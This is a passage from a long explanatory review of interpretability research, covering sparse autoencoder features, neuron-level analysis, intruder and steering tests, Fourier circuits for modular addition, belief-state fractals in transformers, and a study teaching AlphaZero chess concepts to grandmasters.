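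A dictionary trained on texts that each mention one of a thousand animals would need up to fifty active features to describe a giraffe by its shape, but only one if it had a feature for each animal. The sparsity penalty strongly favors features for individual animals, so the dictionary will contain "giraffe", "hippopotamus" and so on.

The giraffe feature would look excellent by most standards. A language model could easily describe it, it would match a human label almost perfectly, and it would probably recur in every training run. Turning it up would make the network treat an animal as a giraffe, because that would change all fifty shape variables together. But someone reading the dictionary would wrongly conclude that the network reasons about species.

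The atomic theory doesn't avoid the problem. Its uniqueness theorem concerns the most economical description of the representations, so in this case the atoms would be the animals. The fifty variables make a smaller dictionary but use many more features per input, which the theorem allows. The theorem doesn't involve what the network's later layers do with the activations.

This is a particular concern for anyone looking for unfamiliar concepts. Some of the fifty variables might measure body proportions that people have never named, and the dictionary would hide them behind a thousand familiar names. A researcher could find them only by checking which differences between animals the later layers respond to.

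A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also make a familiar concept look unfamiliar, because it represents activity as a sum of a few directions whether or not the network works that way. If a network stored a quantity as a position along a curve, an SAE would probably cover the curve with many features, each responding to a short stretch. People might have no name for any of the stretches, even if the quantity were as ordinary as the time of day. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear representations of this general kind, along with representations that the network composes without separate features, among the reasons a neuron may respond to several things without superposition.

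### The 2026 dispute over neurons

One response to these difficulties is to go back to studying neurons instead of training dictionaries. A neuron is part of the network, so it can't be an artefact of a dictionary's random seed or size. People can still misread neurons, and Cammarata argues that they have been doing so for years.

Cammarata now says that the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, testing the neuron against the labels "cat" and "car" would have given two mediocre matches, and most people would have concluded that it combined unrelated concepts. The explanation is easy to check, because suitable V shapes should also activate the neuron in pictures with neither cats nor cars.

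In another example, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it incoherent. Observing these changes as they happen is better evidence of a connection than finding one afterwards, since volunteers in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns even in most random directions.

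In November, Tigges and colleagues published measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the test was easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Paulo and Belrose got much worse results when they rewrote part of a model in natural language, but they replaced thousands of features at once, so the errors could add up.

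At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Arora and colleagues had already built a method for tracing a model's computations from neuron to neuron.

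Other researchers doubt that this changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. A longer summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), includes Hilton's complaint that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and Neel Nanda's view that the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

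The main difficulty seems to be that a neuron can have a clear role while the concept a researcher cares about exists only in a pattern across hundreds of neurons. inneratom-ai showed that such patterns may be large. With the same 2.9% rise in loss allowed, the Gemma 3 models needed from 37.9% (smallest model) to 21.5% (largest) of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% in the part of the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Even if each of those neurons had a good description, a person would still have to work out what they do together.

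The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, the rare tokens that make models behave strangely, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People most need explanations for these inputs, and unfamiliar concepts may be most likely to appear in them. A rare role can also be hard to find in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes, which a smaller sample of text could easily have missed.

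## Testing what a feature does without naming it

Some features follow a regular pattern that nobody can put into words, and others are easy to describe but have no effect on the model. Researchers can study both kinds without a label. They can check whether people recognize the inputs that activate a feature, or change the feature's value inside the model and measure how the output changes.

### Picking the odd one out

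Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the examples that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't say what the examples have in common. In their intruder test, a judge reads five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at about the same strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and the feature's score is the share of correct picks, which would average 20% with random guessing.

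The two researchers judged 105 features of the small language model SmolLM2 135M themselves. They averaged 64% correct, and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Scores for individual features are imprecise, because the researchers usually saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for each. Someone guessing at random on ten sets has a 12% chance of getting at least four right.

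Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as the human judges, with a correlation of 0.83. The human scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores, but only 0.48 with detection scores. So people may be able to recognize some features whose descriptions don't predict which passages activate them. Some of these features may represent concepts without a name, though an ordinary concept with a bad description would produce the same result.

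Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute. A small model turns passages into vectors, and the score measures whether passages that activate the feature lie closer to each other than to passages that don't. The score's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78 after they trained the model further. They trained it only on features that already had good descriptions, so the method may still work best on familiar concepts even though it needs no labels.

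In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine vision networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Across more than 130,000 responses, people were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural images, compared with 50% for guessing. Their scores were no higher for newer networks than for one from almost a decade earlier. But the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, and scores fell sharply when less extreme images were used.

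*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested SAE features from six image models by having 377 participants either predict where a feature would be active in a new image or describe what it represents. The models ranked in a similar order on both tasks, so people seem to find the same models hard in both ways. An individual feature could still be easy to locate but hard to describe.

### When the judge is the problem

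A feature can fail the intruder test because the judge can't detect the pattern. As the judge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, barely above chance, although people and larger models did well on many of the same features.

People can also miss the pattern in what a feature responds to. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and a feature is strongly active on 13, 42, 71 and 84 but not on 21. Few people could identify 21 as the odd one out except by luck. Yet the feature follows an exact rule, and a network studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to add.

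Passing the test doesn't prove much about the network either. As with detection scores, the "whale" feature of a random network would pass easily, and so would a "can't" feature that the judge mistook for one covering all negative contractions.

### Changing a feature inside the model

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene on it. Let x be the activation vector, f the feature's activation and d its direction. Removing the feature (ablation) and strengthening it (amplification) give

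ablation: x′ = x − fd

amplification: x′ = x + sd

where the researcher chooses the strength s. The model then continues from x′, and the researcher measures the change in its output, for example by how much worse it predicts the next token.

An invented model shows why the results can differ from those of an intruder test. Its activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and two of its features, with perpendicular directions of length 1, have activations p and q. The model's score for the word "yes" is

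score = 0 × p + 5 × q

The first feature has activation 1 on passages about whales. People would easily recognize it, but ablating it changes nothing. The second feature has activation 1 on a recipe, a tax form and half a limerick. Ablating it lowers the score by 5, even though people would fail to recognize it. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.1, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions overlaps with any given one by about 1/√2304, or 1/48.

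The second feature clearly affects this model's output, but we can't determine from ablation alone whether it represents an unfamiliar concept or is a mixture of two ordinary features that the dictionary merged. Removing a mixture would also change the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split in the Gemma 2 models. A feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary". Moderate amplification didn't bring the concept into the model's text, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", although it promotes none of the tokens that most activate it. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

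Arad and colleagues gave 100 features per layer two scores. The first measures whether a feature promotes the tokens that activate it, and the second measures whether amplifying the feature makes the promoted tokens more likely. Features in early layers tended to score high only on the first, and features in late layers only on the second. When the researchers kept only features with a high second score, steered texts contained about twice as many of the promoted tokens. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

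The model may still use a feature that scores low on the second measure. The repeated "school" suggests that later layers use the "primary" feature as information about the previous word. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and some may be intermediate steps in a calculation. Those would be hard to describe from either the input or the output, so they are a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts.

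Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured a feature's influence without using any tokens as a label. They amplified the feature and recorded the change in

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. A large change in either direction marks an influential feature. The measure can miss some effects, however. If a feature makes the model switch from 90% "cat" to 90% "dog" and leaves the other top probabilities the same, C doesn't change.

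Across 90 dictionaries, interpretability and success at steering were only weakly related. In about 65% of pairs, the dictionary with the better descriptions also steered better, where 50% would mean no relationship. The relationship disappeared once Wang and colleagues selected the most influential features. Their steering score depends on whether the text expresses a described concept, so an influential feature that nobody can describe would score badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity best tracks a behavior are not reliably the best ones to change.

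Random directions can also be too easy a comparison, because most of them do very little. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for groups of related features in Gemma 2 9B and, as a harder comparison, built three random groups that passed the same initial screening. Steering with the real groups scored between 0.12 and 0.42 for how often the text matched the intended description. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, a range that includes scores such as 0.3 that might otherwise have looked like successes.

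### Addition on a circle

The puzzle about 21 comes from a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 7 + 110 is 117, so the answer is 4. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs in training. It memorized those first and could add the other pairs only much later.

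Labels such as "even" or "greater than 50" would have fitted its activations badly. But the activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the numbers increased, so the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network relied on only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency k, it turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using standard trigonometric identities:

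cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This turns adding numbers into adding angles. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start.

To work through 7 + 110 at frequency 35, divide the circle into 113 steps. The number a sits 35a steps around it, ignoring full turns. This puts 7 at 19 steps (60.5°) and 110 at 8 steps (25.5°). The first identity gives

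0.492 × 0.903 − 0.871 × 0.430 ≈ 0.07

which is the cosine of 86.0°, or 27 steps. The number that sits at 27 steps is 4.

The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the wrong answer 46 scores 0.998 because it is only one step from the correct answer, 4. At frequency 14, it scores 0.29. Adding the cosines across frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

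The circle also explains the earlier puzzle. At frequency 35, the numbers 13, 42, 71 and 84 lie within three steps of 0, so their cosines are close to 1. The number 21 is almost exactly opposite 0, so its cosine is close to −1.

Ablations confirmed that the network uses these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made its predictions worse, and removing everything except the five made them better. In the network's middle layer, ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, represent the result. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

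The same description doesn't fit every network that learns the task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead to different circuits, and some networks use far more frequencies than others. But the idea extends beyond this architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features, combined by trigonometric identities, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

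### A fractal predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted a pattern from mathematics, whereas Nanda and colleagues had noticed a pattern first and then found the mathematics for it.

Researchers trained transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. One such process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who joins partway through gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first digit they see is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the 0 does. If the next digit is also 1, it must be the random one, so the observer knows that a 0 will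 follow.

A list of such probabilities is called a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of each move that produces token x, then the belief state after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

When a process has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about which state the process is in. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this fractal, and they found a close match in a two-dimensional slice of its 64-dimensional activations.

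A search through 64 dimensions might turn up a fractal by accident, so the researchers shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs and repeated the analysis. With the shuffled pairs, the shape collapsed to the center of the triangle. They also fitted the slice on 20% of the inputs, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%.

In another process, many belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token but to different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The network had kept information that would only help predict later tokens. A test of how these activations relate to the next token alone would have missed much of the structure.

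These networks were tiny, and the processes had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use the fractal to update beliefs. In effect, the method matches known concepts using labels from an equation, so it has the same weakness as a linear probe.

The activations also contained something the theory had not predicted. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, the activations partway through the layer form a second fractal, which doesn't match the belief states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, traced it to attention, the component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Attention adds up contributions from all those tokens in parallel, so it can't update a belief one token at a time. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore worked out the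 best belief that such a sum allows:

constrained belief = average belief + the sum of the corrections that each token would justify on its own

This equation accounts for the second fractal. It also correctly predicted that attention in one of the networks would fall by 45% with each step further back.

Theory has since predicted the number of dimensions a network uses. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five processes, each with three hidden states. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The data did not mark the processes as separate, yet the activations came to occupy about ten dimensions. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks still learned to track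 them separately first, even though this made their predictions less accurate.

### The right terms

The second fractal matched no known description until Piotrowski and colleagues derived their equation. The Othello board had likewise seemed to lack a linear representation until researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". When a feature matches no concept, perhaps nobody has described it in the right terms yet.

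In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. They made little progress with probes at first, and later concluded that they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. A dictionary of learned features then led them to ten features that track how many characters have passed since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A judge in an intruder test would have to count characters to see what the passages that activate one of these features have in common.

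The ten features are better described together, as pieces of a single curve in a six-dimensional space, than separately. The position along the curve gives the character count. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated this space, the effect was large only where the next token was a line break. They could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activation for one count with the average for another.

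Amplifying one feature moves the activations in a straight line, which can take them off the curve when a representation is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examined language models on numerical tasks, concludes that effective control has to follow the shape of the representation. If amplifying an unmatched feature produces only nonsense, the problem may be the intervention rather than the feature.

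Even a simple shape can be hard to see without knowing what to look for. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model with one of eight unrelated SAE features at a time as it wrote ordinary text. The features were arranged in a ring, and the active feature occasionally changed, always to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear readout of the transformer's activations identified the active feature 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole setup.

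The average activations for the eight features also seemed to form a ring, but this could have been because the network retained information about the previous feature, which was always a neighbor. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the standard two-dimensional plot, but a Fourier analysis found it in other dimensions. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order fitted best. In networks trained on unsteered text or on random jumps between the features, the true order ranked around the middle. Comparing the true order with the others is important because someone who tries enough formulas will eventually find one that fits.

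The clearest successes come from tasks where researchers could calculate what the network needed to know. No theory allows that calculation for most of what a language model does. Levinson looked for belief states in Gemma 2 9B by testing whether a position in a triangle or similar shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of the three random groups did. Only one of the five also had a positive steering score. It seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person, a concept people already have.

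## Teaching people chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero

If a feature represents an unfamiliar concept, people should be able to learn it from examples, even if nobody can name it. Schut and colleagues tested this on four of the world's best chess players in a 2023 preprint. The concepts came from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The revised version appeared in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

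Earlier researchers had mostly searched AlphaZero for ideas that players already had. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that simple probes could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They also looked for patterns without using labels, but most of what they found in the later layers remains uninterpreted, as Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*.

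### From a line of play to a concept vector

AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero often prefers a line because some concept is more present in it than in the alternatives, so they look for a direction in the network's activity that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones.

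Let zₜ⁺ be the activation vector after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the one after t moves of a rejected line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping this norm small tends to set most of those numbers to zero, so each concept involves few neurons. Sparsity in an SAE instead limits how many features are active at once. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

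A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a solver needs another condition, such as a gap of at least 1 between the two sides. Suppose there are only two neurons, and their activations in the preferred line minus those in the rejected line are (1, 2) after the first move and (1, −1) after the second. The vector (1, 0) then gives a gap of exactly 1 both times, and no vector with a smaller norm gives a gap of at least 1 both times. The second neuron gets a weight of zero because it isn't consistently more active in the preferred line.

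Schut and colleagues add inequalities from other rejected lines, including some that branch off a few moves later, to make accidental solutions less likely. They reverse the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They also skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons. With that many numbers to adjust, a solver can find a vector that satisfies a modest set of inequalities even if no concept underlies the plan. They acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position, so the result depends heavily on how they filtered the candidates.

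### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

To decide which layers to search, the team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The team searched these two layers, treating the extra directions as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contained concepts missing from human ones.

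They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. This selection favors ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

Next came the teachability filter. For each candidate, the team collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one at every move. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's choice of move on fewer than 20% of the test positions. It trained on some of the prototypes by reducing

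loss = sum over training positions of KL(teacher's move probabilities, student's move probabilities)

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The team then checked how often student and teacher chose the same move on prototypes that the student had not seen. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they had reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

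This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes this to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so many candidates may have failed because every late version of AlphaZero had already learned them, rather than because a student couldn't learn them.

The novelty filter compares how well a concept vector can be rebuilt from human games and from AlphaZero's games. The team extracted the main directions of each set of activations, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on for the human games and u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on for AlphaZero's. They then found the weights β and γ that rebuild v best from k directions of each kind:

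novelty = min ‖v − (β₁u₁ʰ + … + βₖuₖʰ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁u₁ᵃ + … + γₖuₖᵃ)‖²

Novelty is the error in reconstructing a concept from human games minus the error in reconstructing it from AlphaZero's games. A candidate passed only if this score was positive for every value of k that the team tried. This test removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 initial candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

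A positive score is fairly weak evidence that a concept is new to people. The score compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, and grandmasters may know things that don't appear in their games. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's own lines of play, which should make them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games. But this advantage can't be overwhelming, since more than a quarter of the candidates failed.

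### Four grandmasters

The participants all held or had held world championship titles. Each of them studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, and worked at home through three phases:

- **Baseline (about two hours):** The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept.
- **Study (about one hour):** The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no name or explanation for any concept.
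- **Test (about two hours):** The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. This counts the baseline puzzles twice, so the number of different positions was between 24 and 32. The preprint gave the results only as percentages, but the journal version adds the counts:

| Player | Baseline | Test | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
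| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

(The preprint lists the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version has 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, when the new count gives 9.)

The evidence that people learned machine concepts is that the players together solved 11 more puzzles, going from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent of each other, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for a single player's improvement. Someone with a constant one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle in two sets of 12 would solve at least three more in the second set 14% of the time.

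The journal version also breaks the results down by concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least about 0.3. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the overall gain is probably more than luck, but it is less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

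### One concept that a player seems to have learned

For one concept, a player solved none of the four baseline puzzles and two of the four test puzzles. In one of the baseline puzzles, the player developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the center. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the player had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed.

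A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the standard values, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. In return, White gets better development and a vulnerable enemy king, but no immediate checkmate. White stands better after this sacrifice with the pawn on h6, but loses without it.

Another puzzle for this concept starts with a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, the move prepares to sacrifice a pawn on the side of the board where White's king stands, which again goes against ordinary advice. The player called the queen move "useful" but found the plan behind it "not natural".

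Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. To understand the concept better, they built a graph linking the vector to human-labeled concepts, and found connections to having more space and to recapturing pieces. Strong players already know all of these ideas, as well as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but the combination and when to use it seem unfamiliar.

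Players didn't improve on five of the concepts, and on two of those they did worse after studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues suggest that the test puzzles may have been harder, that some concepts may be less teachable, or that the players overthought their answers. Four puzzles before and four after are too few to tell these explanations apart. All five concepts had passed the teachability filter, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a world-class player will learn the concept in an hour of study.

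### Would the players have improved anyway?

The study had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between. Such players might also have improved by getting used to this kind of position.

The players could also have learned a general lesson instead of the specific concepts. The team selected positions where a slightly weaker AlphaZero would choose a different move, so the obvious move was probably wrong more often than usual. A player who noticed this during the study phase could do better on the test just by distrusting their first choice. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues raise the possibility of such priming, but argue that top players may be less susceptible because they already look for hidden ideas. Their argument is reasonable, although the players in the study missed 39 of the 52 baseline puzzles.

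The results for the student networks make a general benefit more likely. Students trained on concept prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions. The prototypes seem to be good training material for chess as a whole, and could be for grandmasters too. Unlike the network experiment, the human one had no control that could reveal this.

The scoring causes another problem, because a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. A player might lose credit for an equally good move, or gain it by picking up AlphaZero's general style. Matching AlphaZero's moves is usually an improvement, since it is much stronger, but it doesn't show that the player has grasped a particular concept. And since every puzzle called for the concept the player had studied, players weren't tested on recognizing when it didn't apply.

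Using new puzzles in the test is less of a problem. It rules out memorized answers, and the team assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither set should be harder on average. But four puzzles are too few for random assignment to even out differences in difficulty. Each concept also had only one learner, so we cannot tell whether the first player gained the most because of the player or the concepts.

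A better test would teach concept A to some players and concept B to others, then give everyone puzzles for both. Practice, priming and imitation of AlphaZero's style should raise both scores, while learning a specific concept should mainly raise the score for that concept. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* describes a related safeguard in a 2025 study of ordinary chess tactics, where one group of learners received useful explanations of the recommended moves, another received placebo explanations, and a third received none.

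Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. The results make it more likely that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. But they don't show that any of the 13 vectors corresponds to a single idea in a player's mind, or that the components of those ideas were new to people.

### What later researchers have added

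Later studies have built more on the method for finding concepts than on the experiment in teaching them. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, which makes the extraction hard to repeat exactly. But Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes they used with the grandmasters, so another team could run a controlled teaching study without access to AlphaZero.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the comparison between preferred and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, and combines it with SAEs. The code is public, which makes the approach easier to check, but the paper doesn't test whether people can learn the results.

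Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used sparse concept vectors on a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. All six concepts they looked for were human ones, such as control of the center. In early layers, the vectors detected well-defined concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%. They conclude that the later layers develop "alien" representations. However, accuracy would also drop if those layers discarded information that was no longer needed to choose a move, so the drop alone isn't evidence of unfamiliar concepts.

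*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses concepts extracted from a chess program to guide a language model's commentary. It cites Schut and colleagues as a reason to extract concepts from the program instead of computing them by human rules, but the concepts it uses already have labels from the engine Stockfish. Expert players rated the commentary, but the study did not test whether anyone learned from it.

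Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured whether descriptions of an engine's plan improved play. A language model turned the engine's plan for a puzzle into text, and a player used the text to play the puzzle out against several possible replies. Stockfish then scored the final position, and the researchers compared the result with the same player's score without a description. This avoids counting only one move as correct. In tests on 100 puzzles with language models as the players, written plans helped, though usually less than the raw list of moves. Naming the relevant concepts typically made little difference.

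That result supports the choice to teach the grandmasters with worked examples, since knowing that a position involves a fork doesn't tell a player what to do about it. Cui and colleagues report that their descriptions helped human players too. But each description was for the puzzle the player was about to solve, so the experiment measured how well players follow advice, not whether they learned something they could apply elsewhere.

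Press and Golubev's method includes the missing near misses. A language model writes short programs that check whether a position has some property, such as more active pieces, and keeps the properties that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones. To see whether a property explains a particular move, they test it on new positions, including near misses that follow the same early moves but lose the advantage later. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the original examples perfectly but fail this test, because the pawn is there whether or not White keeps the advantage. The same kind of test would show whether a grandmaster had learned when a concept applies.

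Fifteen titled players compared explanations from this method with explanations that the same language models gave when asked directly. They preferred this method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. The study didn't measure whether the explanations improved anyone's play. Because the method doesn't use the engine's internals, the properties it finds may not be the ones the engine uses.

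People can also learn from strong programs without extracting any concepts. Chess masters who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advances a rook's pawn to restrict the enemy king. In Go, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research by Shin and colleagues showing that human play improved after superhuman programs arrived, as players broke away from traditional strategies. Those players had years to study the programs' moves and did not need anyone to extract concept vectors first. A future teaching study could therefore usefully include a comparison group that spends the same amount of time on AlphaZero's best games.

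## New words for machine concepts and whether they are needed

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas without having names for them, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that names are still worth inventing. They argue that new words help guard against confirmation bias, because people are less likely to assume that an unfamiliar word has a familiar meaning. Words can also be combined, so people who know "house" can understand "houseboat" and "courthouse". Similarly, someone with a word for what a model treats as a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

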